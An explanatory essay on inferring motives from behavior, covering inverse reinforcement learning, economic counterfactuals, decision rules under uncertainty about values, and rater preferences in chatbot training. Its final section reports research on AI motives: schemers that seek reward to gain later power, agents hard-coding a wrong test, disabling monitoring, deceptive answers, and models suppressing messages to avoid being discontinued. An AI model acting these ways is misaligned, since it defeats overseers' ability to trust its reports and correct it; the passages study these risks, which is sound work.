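The researchers in these experiments started with two or three motives and looked for a situation that would separate them. The problem is harder in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because every possible reward function is a candidate. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn by watching the same agent in several environments. Their agent always acts optimally, and its rewards depend only on the state.

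They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only how we write the rewards down. Four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behavior in every possible environment as four with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the difference is like that between dollars and cents. Experimental ambiguity concerns reward functions that agree in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behavior in others. More environments can remove this kind. (Amin and Singh set aside the reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behavior in any environment.)

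Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square *x*, sometimes passing through another square, *y*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may like *y* somewhat too. Rearranging the walls so that *x* is far away and *y* is close will show which is true, and can also show how much the agent likes *y*. Suppose the agent goes to *y* when *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is 4, but goes to *x* when the distances are 10 and 5. If we assume a discount factor of 0.9, that the agent stays at whichever square it goes to, and that no other square matters, then *y* is worth between about 0.48 (0.9⁷) and 0.59 (0.9⁵) times as much as *x*.

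An experimenter who could arrange any environment would need only a few to infer how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first finds the best state by knockout, pairing off the states and letting the agent in each one stay or switch to its partner. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each round uses one environment and halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the agent gambles, the experimenter makes the odds worse in the next round, and if it stays, the experimenter makes them better. This continues until the experimenter has located the state's value between the two extremes. For 100 states and an accuracy of one hundredth, each of the three steps takes about 7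 rounds, for a total of about 21 environments.

Nobody can change a person's environment at will. When the choice is limited to a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose always picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. They prove that this method needs only somewhat more environments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated mazes of 100 squares, with one reward of 10 and five rewards of 1. With a single maze, even the best of the many standard methods they tried misjudged the reward on some square by more than 5.

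### When two environments are enough

An agent that takes better actions more often reveals more about its rewards in each environment. For such an agent, Cao and colleagues prove that two suitable environments are enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant, if its rewards are the same in both.

In the example of the walk to the park, the observer had seen a person set out from home 90% of the time and stay in the park 95% of the time, and four different reward functions fitted that behavior. Suppose the path now closes, so the person ends up at home whether they set out or stay. Whatever comes later is the same for both actions, so the choice depends only on their immediate rewards. If the person now sets out 27% of the time, the reward for setting out must be about 1 less than the reward for staying, since log(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. Of the four reward functions, only the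 one for someone who dislikes the walk and likes the park fits. The only others that fit are versions of it that add the same number to every reward.

Changing the discount factor can also separate the motives, as closing the path does. Suppose the path stays open and we observe a second person with the same rewards but less patience, whose discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9. If both dislike the walk and like the park, the impatient one will set out only about 67% of the time, because the benefit of the park comes later. If both like setting out itself, as the log-probability reward implies, the impatient one will still set out 90% of the time. However, it is difficult to find two people who are known to want exactly the same things.

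What makes two environments different enough? A change to the reward function escapes notice in one environment if it amounts to potential shaping there. To escape notice in both, it has to be potential shaping in both at once. Write *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the two potentials, with the sign reversed for convenience, and γ₁ and γ₂ for the discount factors. E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. The condition is that

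*w*₁(*s*) − γ₁E₁[*w*₁(*s′*)] = *w*₂(*s*) − γ₂E₂[*w*₂(*s′*)] for every state and action

holds only when at least one of the potentials is the same in every state. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing.

That definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. They write the equations as a matrix with a row for each combination of state and action and two columns for each state. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none can be built from the others. To meet the definition, the rank must be one less than the total number of columns. The park example has four columns, so it needs a rank of 3. Watching the person both with the path open and with it closed gives 3,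 but watching twice with the path open gives 2, however long the observer watches.

The environments don't have to be very different. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes go astray, and changing the chance of a stray move from 40% to 20% was enough. They also tried 100 pairs of randomly generated environments, and every pair was different enough.

Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for preferences about anything the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. If we added 5 to the reward for every rainy day, the person would behave exactly as before, since they can't make it rain. We can learn from their walks whether rain makes them less keen on the park, but not whether they would rather live somewhere drier. The sailor who always spends one month at sea and the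 next ashore presents the same problem, and comparing a patient sailor with an impatient one wouldn't help. To find out whether a sailor prefers being at sea or ashore, someone would have to let them stay ashore.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in estimating behavior become large errors in the reward. Suppose we make setting out fail 1% of the time instead of closing the path completely. This pair of environments passes the test, but the person who dislikes the walk would now choose to set out about 89.95% of the time instead of 90%, while the person with the log-probability reward would stay at 90%. An observer would need more than a million observations to tell them apart with any confidence, compared with a few dozen if the path were closed.

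An observer who only wants to predict behavior may not need to know the full reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that observing a person in two environments is enough to predict their behavior in a third if and only if observing them in the third would reveal nothing new about their rewards. In one simulation, an agent crossed a grid in a changing wind. Because the agent couldn't influence the wind, its rewards could never be fully identified. But after observing agents under four wind patterns, the researchers could predict what an agent would do under any other.

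### Choosing which environment to watch next

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so the observer's choice of environments matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses environments from a fixed list.

During a warm-up phase, the observer watches the person in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. The program then calculates how strongly behavior in each environment depends on the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. The observer watches the person in the environment where that dependence is strongest and updates the estimate, and the program repeats the calculation.

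The guarantee limits how much a program would lose, measured by the person's true rewards, if it planned with the estimated reward function. After the warm-up, doubling the total number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound on the loss in the worst environment on the list. The bound also depends on how many independent aspects of the reward function the environments can reveal, while the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If there are 100 environments but only 10 aspects to learn, the bound is about a tenth of the one Villin and colleagues can prove for taking the environments in turn.

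They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes. Without the warm-up, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn learned from 100. With the warm-up, it needed about 60 demonstrations to learn as much, so the warm-up, which the proof requires, seems excessive in practice. When all the environments were about equally informative, choosing among them made little difference.

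The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows the observer that it likes all the squares it can reach equally. Closing the path to the park is informative in a similar way, because it removes the future benefit that the observer could not separate from the walk itself.

The guarantee requires that the reward function be a weighted sum of known features and that the observer know how consistently the person chooses better actions. If the person does worse than assumed, the bound grows in proportion to the shortfall. For environments that aren't on the list, there is an additional error that depends on aspects of the reward function that can't be learned from any listed environment. More demonstrations in the listed environments don't reduce this error.

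### When a new situation doesn't help

All of these theorems assume that the person wants the same things in every environment, but changing the situation can change the motive. Reading a flyer may lower people's opinion of the charity, and being able to hide the consequences of a choice may make selfishness seem more acceptable in that situation.

Observers can sometimes detect this, because there may be no single reward function that fits both environments. In the park example, the person's choices at home before and after the closure, and in the park before it, determine the rewards. Those rewards imply that once the path closes behind anyone who leaves, a person in the park will almost never go home. If the person keeps leaving 5% of the time, something in the model is wrong. Their wants may have changed when the path closed, but they may also have failed to notice the closure, or the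 observer may have misjudged their patience.

People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The householders near Chicago met what looked like an ordinary fundraiser, but students in a laboratory know that someone designed their choice. Larson and Capra hid each student's choice from the experimenters for this reason, and AI systems that recognize tests raise the same difficulty. The situations that would reveal most about a motive can also be the hardest to stage. To learn whether the shopkeeper is honest from duty, an observer would need to watch them without their suspecting it, while they are certain that nobody will ever find out what they do. Other revealing situations are too dangerous or too rare to arrange, such as one in which the shopkeeper could ruin a rival for good.

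New situations can't by themselves separate goals from mistakes, because the theorem that any goal fits any behavior holds even if we know what a person would do in every situation. Suppose Irene loses to her grandson nine times out of ten but beats strangers who play as well as he does. We would naturally conclude that she lets him win, but only by assuming that she wants to beat the strangers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they treated contributions to a pot shared with computers as a misunderstanding. They were surely right that hardly anyone wants to give money to a computer program, but they didn't learn this from how people played the game.

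## When not knowing the motive leads to the wrong action

An observer may not need to know someone's motive. A waiter can bring a regular customer the usual lentil curry without knowing whether the customer avoids meat for health or for the animals' sake. But if the kitchen runs out of curry and the waiter has to suggest something else, the right suggestion can depend on the customer's reason.

### A test for harmless ambiguity

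Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. Write *R*₀ for the person's true reward function, *f*(*R*) for the data that a reward function *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) for the result someone wants to work out from it, such as a prediction or a plan. The data are good enough for that use if, for every *R*,

*f*(*R*) = *f*(*R*₀) implies *g*(*R*) = *g*(*R*₀)

The data determine a result only if every reward function that fits the data leads to that result. If some lead to different results, more computing power won't help, because nothing a program calculates from the data can resolve the ambiguity.

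The easiest task is predicting the same behavior in the same conditions. The result to predict is the behavior already observed, so the test is always met. Skalse and Abate likewise note that a program has to recover a person's real intentions if it is meant to understand their preferences, but not if it only imitates them.

Recommending more of what people already choose is nearly as easy. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. A cyclist who avoids a steep, badly lit road may be avoiding the hill or the dark. The best recommendation today is the same either way, but it might change if the city put up streetlights.

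Skalse and colleagues show that most of the kinds of data they studied are good enough for finding the best policy in one fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the options. Suppose the customer likes curry best, then soup, then salad. They can order soup now, or wait for a table where they are equally likely to get curry or find only salad left. Their ranking doesn't show which choice is better, because that depends on how much they prefer curry to soup and soup to salad.

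Skalse and colleagues add that programs often fail to find the best policy, so it may be safer to know how the person ranks all the policies. Two customers who both like curry best may rank the rest of the menu differently.

### Which predictions survive a change

When conditions change, the same data may no longer be enough, as when the path to the park closed. Economists face this problem whenever they predict the effects of a new policy. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which of these predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices. The agents in these models choose better options more often than worse ones.

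| What changes | Does past behavior settle the new behavior? |
|---|---|
| Payoffs rise or fall by amounts known in advance | Yes |
| An option disappears | Yes, unless some states disappear with it, which calls for a further check |
| A new option appears | Yes, if its payoffs are a known mix of the existing options' payoffs |
| Payoffs change by a percentage | Only under very restrictive conditions |
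| One group of people gets another group's payoffs | Only in special cases |
| Actions lead to different outcomes | Usually not |

Stronger assumptions make more predictions possible. For example, if researchers know how demand affects a firm's profits and the firm can't influence demand, they can predict how the firm would respond to larger swings in demand.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to illustrate the difference between a known amount and a percentage. Each period, the firm decides whether to be in a market. It pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost while it stays, and recovers some scrap value when it leaves. Economists rarely have data on all three amounts, so they often assume one is zero. The table shows the true firm and two models that match its behavior exactly. The last five rows are for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

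| | True firm | Model with no scrap value | Model with no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entering now | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance with a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Firm's gain from the subsidy of 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
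| Firm's gain from the 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The true firm's entry cost is 9, so cutting it by 10% is the same as cutting it by 0.9. In the model with no scrap value, the entry cost has to be negative to explain why firms enter at all, so a 10% cut acts as a small tax and the model predicts less entry. In the model with no fixed cost, the entry cost is huge, so the same cut acts as a huge subsidy.

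The two models differ from the truth only by potential shaping. If being in the market has a potential of 10 and being out of it has a potential of 0, then with the simulation's discount factor of 0.95, entering pays 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 more, leaving pays 10 less, and each period of staying pays 0.5 less. This gives the model with no scrap value. A potential of −110 for being in the market gives the other model. A subsidy of 0.9 doesn't change these extra terms, so they still cancel over time. A percentage cut shrinks the extra term for entering but not the others, so they no longer cancel.

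The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching land between crops and other uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices to help estimate these costs, and the estimates contradicted the assumption. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in what crops earn. But when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertilizer tax, one version predicted that farmers would plant more and the other that they would plant less.

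Predicting behavior correctly is also not enough to judge whether people are better off. In the earlier example, one person goes to the park because they enjoy it (0 for home, 1 for the park), and the other goes to get away from home (−1 for home, 0 for the park). If both sometimes stay at home anyway, and something doubles the strength of all their feelings, both will choose the park more consistently, by the same amount. But the first person will be better off than before, and the second will be worse off.

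When a prediction isn't settled, researchers can still report a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, calculates bounds on outcomes such as average welfare, and mild extra assumptions gradually narrow them. Someone who has to act then needs a way to choose using only that range.

### Ordering dinner for someone else

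Suppose an AI assistant has to order dinner for a person who never eats meat. Until now the person has eaten at places with only one vegetarian dish, so their orders fit a concern for health and a concern for animals equally well. Tonight's restaurant offers a salad, a fried vegetarian dish, and cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter.

In the invented values below, someone who avoids meat for health wants to avoid the fat in the first two dishes. Someone who avoids it for the animals' sake accepts all three dishes and cares about taste. The assistant assigns a 25% probability to the health motive and 75% to concern for animals.

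| Dish | Value if the motive is health | Value if the motive is animals | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivated meat | 0 | 10 | **7.5** | 0 | 7 |
| Fried dish | 4 | 8 | 7.0 | 4 | **3** |
| Salad | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | **5** | 5 |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes three rules for such decisions, and here each leads to a different dish. Maximizing expected value leads to cultivated meat. Maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case, leads to the salad. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one for the true motive. This leads to the fried dish, which falls short by 3 if the motive is health (7 − 4) and by 2 if it is animals (10 − 8), so its largest regret is 3.

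If the restaurant also offered plain rice, worth 3 whatever the motive, the assistant could rule it out under any rule because the fried dish is better either way. Manski thinks a decision maker can claim only that a choice among the remaining options is reasonable, not optimal.

Manski mainly criticizes the habit of picking one of the theories that fit the data, often the simplest, and acting as if it were true. The dinner example shows how this can lead to a worse choice. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the motive is health. An assistant that acted on the likelier motive would order cultivated meat, which has an expected value of 6. The fried dish has a higher expected value, 6.4, although it isn't the best dish for either motive.

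Decision theory also assumes that the list of possibilities is complete. The person might avoid meat for religious reasons and find cultivated meat deeply offensive, giving it a value of −50, while valuing the other two dishes as someone concerned about animals would. If this motive had a 5% chance and the other two kept their relative probabilities, the expected value of cultivated meat would fall to about 4.6 and the fried dish would be the best choice. An assistant that never considered the religious motive would order the cultivated meat.

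Using these rules for value learning raises another difficulty. Manski assumes that society has already decided what counts as welfare and that the uncertainty is about facts, such as how well a medical treatment works. The assistant is uncertain about the person's values, so it has to compare a 7 under one motive with a 10 under the other. If the person always chooses the best option, their choices can't show how the two numbers compare, because doubling a reward function doesn't change which option is best. But doubling the values in the health column changes the answer from all three rules. Expected value and maximin now pick the fried dish, and minimax regret picks the salad. The assistant therefore needs other evidence of how much is at stake for the person under each motive.

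### What it is worth to ask

If the assistant asks and gets an honest answer, it can order salad if the motive is health and cultivated meat if the motive is concern for animals. The expected value is then 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.25, compared with 7.5 without asking, so the answer is worth 1.75. Asking also raises the worst case from 5 to 7 and reduces the largest regret from 3 to 0.

The answer is less useful if people misstate their motives to look better. Suppose 40% of people with a health motive claim to care about animals because it sounds nobler, while everyone with an animal motive answers truthfully. The assistant should still act on the answer, but it will sometimes order cultivated meat for someone who doesn't want it. The expected value drops to 8.55, so asking adds only 1.05. If interrupting the person reduces the value by 1.5, the assistant should ask when it can count on an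 honest answer and otherwise order without asking.

Asking the person is more worthwhile if the assistant orders dinner every week, because the person has to answer only once and the answer helps with every new menu.

An assistant that can't ask, and never hears whether the person enjoyed the meal, can still reduce its risk by varying what it orders. Manski describes a planner who is unsure which of two treatments is better and gives some patients one and some the other to avoid being completely wrong. Similarly, over a series of dinners, ordering the fried dish five times out of six and the salad once gives an average regret of 2.5 whichever motive is true, while the average could be 3 if the assistant ordered the fried dish every time.

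### Learning from many people as if they were one

To train a chatbot, developers typically collect comparisons from many raters, who each see two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually assigns each answer a single score, as if all the raters wanted the same thing and their choices differed only by chance.

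In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined what happens when that assumption is false. They call anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the data "hidden context", and a rater's motive is one example. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training combines the raters' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins against the others.

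The usual model assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. In the simple case where raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Options with more wins therefore get higher scores, however strongly the raters felt about them.

Suppose 60% of raters avoid meat for the animals' sake and 40% for their health. They value the dishes as shown in the table, and each always picks the dish they prefer. Cultivated meat wins 60% of its comparisons, the fried dish 50% and the salad 40%. The program therefore recommends cultivated meat to everyone, including the 40% who like it least, and the average value is 6. If the program were given the values but had to recommend one dish to everyone, it would choose the fried one, which averages 6.4 even though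 it is nobody's favorite. If it could tell the two groups apart, it could recommend each group's favorite, for an average of 8.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the health-minded raters pretend to prefer the fried dish to the salad, the fried dish wins 70% of its comparisons and overtakes cultivated meat. These raters then get a dish worth 4 to them instead of one worth 0. The data would overstate how much people like fried food, and the developers couldn't detect this from the comparisons.

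The proposed remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range means raters may be judging by different standards. In experiments with chatbot data, this method detected hidden context and made the resulting system less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. But if raters had only compared lentil curry with steak, they would all agree, and the method could not detect that they would disagree about cultivated meat.

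### Several priorities in one rater

Separating the raters would not solve the problem if each rater also has conflicting priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges a decision rule by several priorities at once. Its running example is a runaway trolley that will hit one of two groups of people. Someone may want an automated rule to save as many people as possible, to save their own family, and to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately.

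The last of these priorities can't be applied to one case at a time, because whether a rule harms a group disproportionately depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. A rater looking at a single case therefore can't express it. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind can't be detected from such comparisons, even if the program is designed to allow for them. Others affect the comparisons in misleading ways. Similarly, a diner who wants fried food at most twice a week might choose the fried dish on Monday and the salad on Thursday, and a program that analyzed each dinner separately would treat these choices as inconsistent.

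A rater may also be unable to decide. A person asked whether a trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers may feel torn because both matter greatly to them. They may not care whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they have to answer and pick at random, both questions produce the same data. But an assistant acting for them can make either choice when they are indifferent, while it has good reason to stop and ask when they are torn.

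Standard models fit exactly when neither problem arises, according to Flanigan and Si. In simulations, forcing undecided people to choose caused large errors by some measures and modest ones by others. Letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

Flanigan and Si cite evidence that real raters have this difficulty. In recent studies, including work on who should receive a donated kidney, people sometimes found such comparisons hard and answered them inconsistently or with little confidence. They also cite a 2024 study of language models in which ignoring ties made the learned preferences less accurate. So a rater's choice may reflect a settled preference, a guess, or whichever priority came to mind first. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those statements to interpret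 their comparisons. This would help most with priorities that comparisons can't reveal, though people may not report their motives accurately.

### The case for leaving motives alone

In *Do motives matter?*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) argues that searching for someone's real motive is misguided in most ordinary social situations.

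The argument starts from the claim that people usually have more than enough reasons for what they do. When Desmond Tutu went to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize, he could look forward to an honor, a large sum of money and a chance to speak out against apartheid. To decide whether to go, he only had to judge that the reasons in favor together outweighed those against. He didn't need to work out how much each reason counted or whether he would have gone without the money. Goodin expects such cases to be common, partly because well-run societies arrange things so that people usually benefit from doing good.

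People may still want to know their motives to judge their own character. Goodin replies that the answer would be worthless when the motives lead to the same action, because nothing depends on it and no one can check it. People could attribute nobler or baser motives to themselves and still act the same way.

Asking about motives can also do harm. Donors may decide not to give if they have to prove that they are acting from pure altruism, and a coalition may fall apart if its members have to agree on why they support a law. Goodin recommends the approach American courts took at the time. When there was evidence that officials had adopted a policy out of prejudice, the courts required the agency to show that the policy served a legitimate purpose, and upheld it if the agency could.

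Much of this is right, and it fits Skalse and colleagues' test. If every motive a person might have leads to the same action in the situation, there is no practical reason to find out which one they have. The waiter with the lentil curry doesn't need to know the motive. Goodin's point about reasons taken together is also a reason to be cautious with surveys, since respondents may never have worked out the separate weights they are asked to give.

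But the argument is about the person who acts, and Goodin makes an exception for observers, who need to know our motives to predict what we will do when circumstances change. An AI system learning a person's values is in the same position as these observers. It also has to choose for the person, who can't correct a choice they haven't yet seen.

Goodin also thinks that a person's motives rarely favor different actions. That may be true when the person's life stays much the same, but an assistant that keeps offering new products, menus and ways of doing things will keep creating situations where they do. For example, two motives that led to the same choice at every meal for years lead to different choices when cultivated meat is offered.

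Goodin's worry about intrusive questions suggests a compromise. The assistant could ask the diner whether they would eat meat grown from cells, without asking why they avoid meat. This question is better for tonight's dinner because it is less personal and easier to answer accurately, but it is less useful for later decisions. If the diner says no because of the fat, the assistant won't learn that reason, so it still won't know whether they would mind leather shoes.

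## Inferring an AI system's motives from its behavior

In the dinner example, an AI assistant tried to infer a person's motives. The person has the same problem with the assistant. It may recommend a dish because it aims to give the diner a good meal, or because training has rewarded it for high ratings. Either motive could lead to a good recommendation. The difference would matter if the assistant found an easier way to get high ratings than recommending good food.

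Most AI assistants are language models. They first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of their behavior.

### Why training can't choose between motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, starts from the fact that this kind of training rewards only what a system does. Training strengthens any pattern of computation that leads to well-rewarded behavior, regardless of the motive behind it. It therefore equally favors motives that produce the same rewarded behavior.

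The author counts a pattern as a motive if it favors actions based on a prediction that they will bring about some outcome. This definition can be used to predict behavior without requiring anything inside the system that looks like a human motive. It also fits any behavior, because we can always describe a system as wanting to take exactly the actions it takes, as we could with Irene's chess moves.

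Three kinds of motives would lead an AI system to earn the most reward. The system might want reward itself, or want training to select it. It might be what the author calls a schemer, which wants something that comes later and seeks reward because that gets it into use, where it can gain the power to achieve its goal. Or it might have several narrower drives that together happen to earn full reward.

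Suppose training gives a coding agent 1 point for each test its program passes, plus up to 5 points from a reward model that scores how good the work looks. One task comes with ten tests, but one of them wrongly requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent that wants to do what its user intended writes a correct program, passes nine tests and reports the mistake. Agents from the other three families add a line that returns 5 for that sum, and score one more point. The table shows how the four might differ later.

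| Situation | Wants reward | Wants power for a later goal | Patchwork of drives | Wants what the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task with a wrong test | Passes all ten | Passes all ten | Passes all ten | Passes nine and reports the error |
| Developers credibly offer high reward for harmful work | Accepts | Probably declines, to stay in use | Depends on the drives | Declines |
| Real use, with a chance to disable monitoring | Probably acts as if it could still be in training | Takes the chance if it looks real | Depends on the drives, and may carry on as in training | Leaves the monitoring on |

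The offer in the second row could expose an agent that wants reward, but not a schemer or an agent that wants to be selected, because both of those have a reason to behave well while developers are deciding whether to use them.

The incorrect test also discourages the motive the developers wanted. They could correct the test, or tell the agent during training that it may add special cases. Either change would make following instructions and earning reward lead to the same program.

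### Where the tie is broken

Three motives made a gift at the door equally likely, so the gift didn't change their relative odds. The author compares training to this kind of Bayesian updating. If several motives earn full reward, which one a system ends up with depends on what made some more likely to begin with.

Pretraining is one such influence, and in late 2025 the author judged that it still strongly shaped how models behaved after reinforcement learning. Many models probably finished training without learning some cheats that would have increased their reward, because they had never tried them. A system can therefore end up with a motive that yields less than the maximum reward, and that motive could be the one its developers intended.

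Other influences favor different motives. One general motive may take less of a network to store than a long list of drives. There are many more possible later goals than ways of wanting reward, which favors schemers. But working out how today's test serves a distant goal takes extra computation, which favors simpler motives. A schemer that only needs to earn reward during training might also gradually lose its other goal. The author doesn't put numbers on any of these influences, so we can't tell from them how likely each family is.

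The model also leaves out several factors. Developers test systems and retrain the ones they dislike, which counts against a system that openly seeks reward but may favor a schemer that is good at passing tests. An early penalty may stop a system from ever trying a cheat that would later have been rewarded. The author has since stressed that systems may also change their own motives by reflecting on them, and that this could matter most.

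Training may also change what a system believes instead of what it wants. An agent that loses a point for reporting the incorrect test might conclude that its user wants every test to pass, even incorrect ones. It would then add the same line as an agent that wants reward. The two agents would behave differently if the developers convinced them that nobody wanted such lines.

### Two unknowns at once

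We can often infer a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that language models are harder to interpret than animals because both their beliefs and their goals are uncertain. We can assume that a hungry dog wants food, and infer from its behavior where it thinks the food is. We have no equally safe assumption about what a language model wants, so it is even harder than with human choices to tell which combination of beliefs and desires produced its behavior.

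Because different motives can produce the same behavior, it is hard to tell whether a model is deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues study strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. A false statement alone doesn't show that a model is trying to do this, as three of their examples illustrate.

In one case, a prompt told the model that it was a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, that nobody else knew about a recent incident there, and that power outages could explain anything odd in the security records. The president then asked whether there had been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model.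 Gemini kept calling itself Qwen even under questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself, in which case its answers were false but honest.

In the third example, Gemma, a smaller Google model, received a multiple-choice question about viruses. According to the prompt, a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and Gemma was to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Gemma may have been seeking a compromise between refusing and giving a letter as instructed, though it may also have tried to deceive the user and failed to keep quiet about it.

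Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly. A dog that wants to go out and play may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical, it probably isn't responding to what the owner thinks and has just learned that whining opens doors.

### Changing the situation for a model

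Researchers can vary situations more easily for models than for people, because they can run the same model thousands of times without it remembering earlier runs. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this with 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model.

The researchers varied 12 features of these scenarios independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal:

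- whether the instructions gave the model a goal
- whether its goal conflicted with what people wanted
- whether it faced replacement or restriction
- whether people would review its actions
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything
- whether its written reasoning was private

The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or to avoid doing things people would disapprove of.

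In 628,653 samples, the strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what all 12 features could explain about when models misbehaved. This share was between 30% and 70% for most models and didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. Of the clear effects of a stated goal or a conflict of goals, 92% were increases in misbehavior.

The models misbehaved at similar rates whether or not misbehaving would achieve anything. A model that suppresses a message to avoid being discontinued should do so less often when suppressing it wouldn't work, so this is weak evidence that the models weren't acting mainly to achieve the outcome. It is weak because the scenarios often presented whether misbehaving would work less prominently than the threats and conflicts, and the researchers don't know what the models believed about it.

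Large effects can also have innocent explanations. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless their goal conflicted with the user's. The transcripts showed that they often asked the user for clarification before sending anything. A conflict of goals can lead a model to ask for clarification as well as to sabotage, so the lower sending rate alone doesn't show sabotage.

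Järviniemi and colleagues also had to alter their first scenarios because models almost never misbehaved in them. They tested each change on random combinations of features to avoid tuning the scenarios to one favored explanation. They still conclude that their results don't directly settle whether the models had misaligned motives.

### The same conflict in different forms

People can easily mistake a low rate of harmful behavior for a sign of good motives. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied choices in which a model must do something harmful to keep its assigned goal. They tested one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

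The researchers first had the model compare goals with one another and harms with one another, to score each goal for importance and each harm for severity. A simple formula that added the effects of the two scores explained over half of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards harm in 252 conflicts. The rate of harmful actions changed enormously when the researchers presented 94 of these conflicts in different ways, even though the formula's fit suggests that the model weighs the goal against the harm.

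| How the model encountered the conflict | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| A short scenario, answered in a sentence | 48% |
| The same scenario, answered by choosing a software tool | 74% |
| A mailbox, with a statement that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45% |
| The same mailbox, where the model had to work that out from open messages | 25% |
| A mailbox where the model also had to find the messages | 3% |

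In the last row, the model took the harmful action in 3% of runs, refused in about 13%, and did neither in the other 84%. It therefore took the harmful action in between one in six and one in five of the runs where it made a decision. An observer who saw only the 3% figure could mistake a failure to notice the conflict, or to finish dealing with it, for a refusal to do harm.

### Asking a model how motivated it is

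Researchers can also ask models about their motives, as they do with volunteers and vegetarians. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do a wide range of tasks. The models' ratings were consistent when asked twice, with an average correlation of .88.

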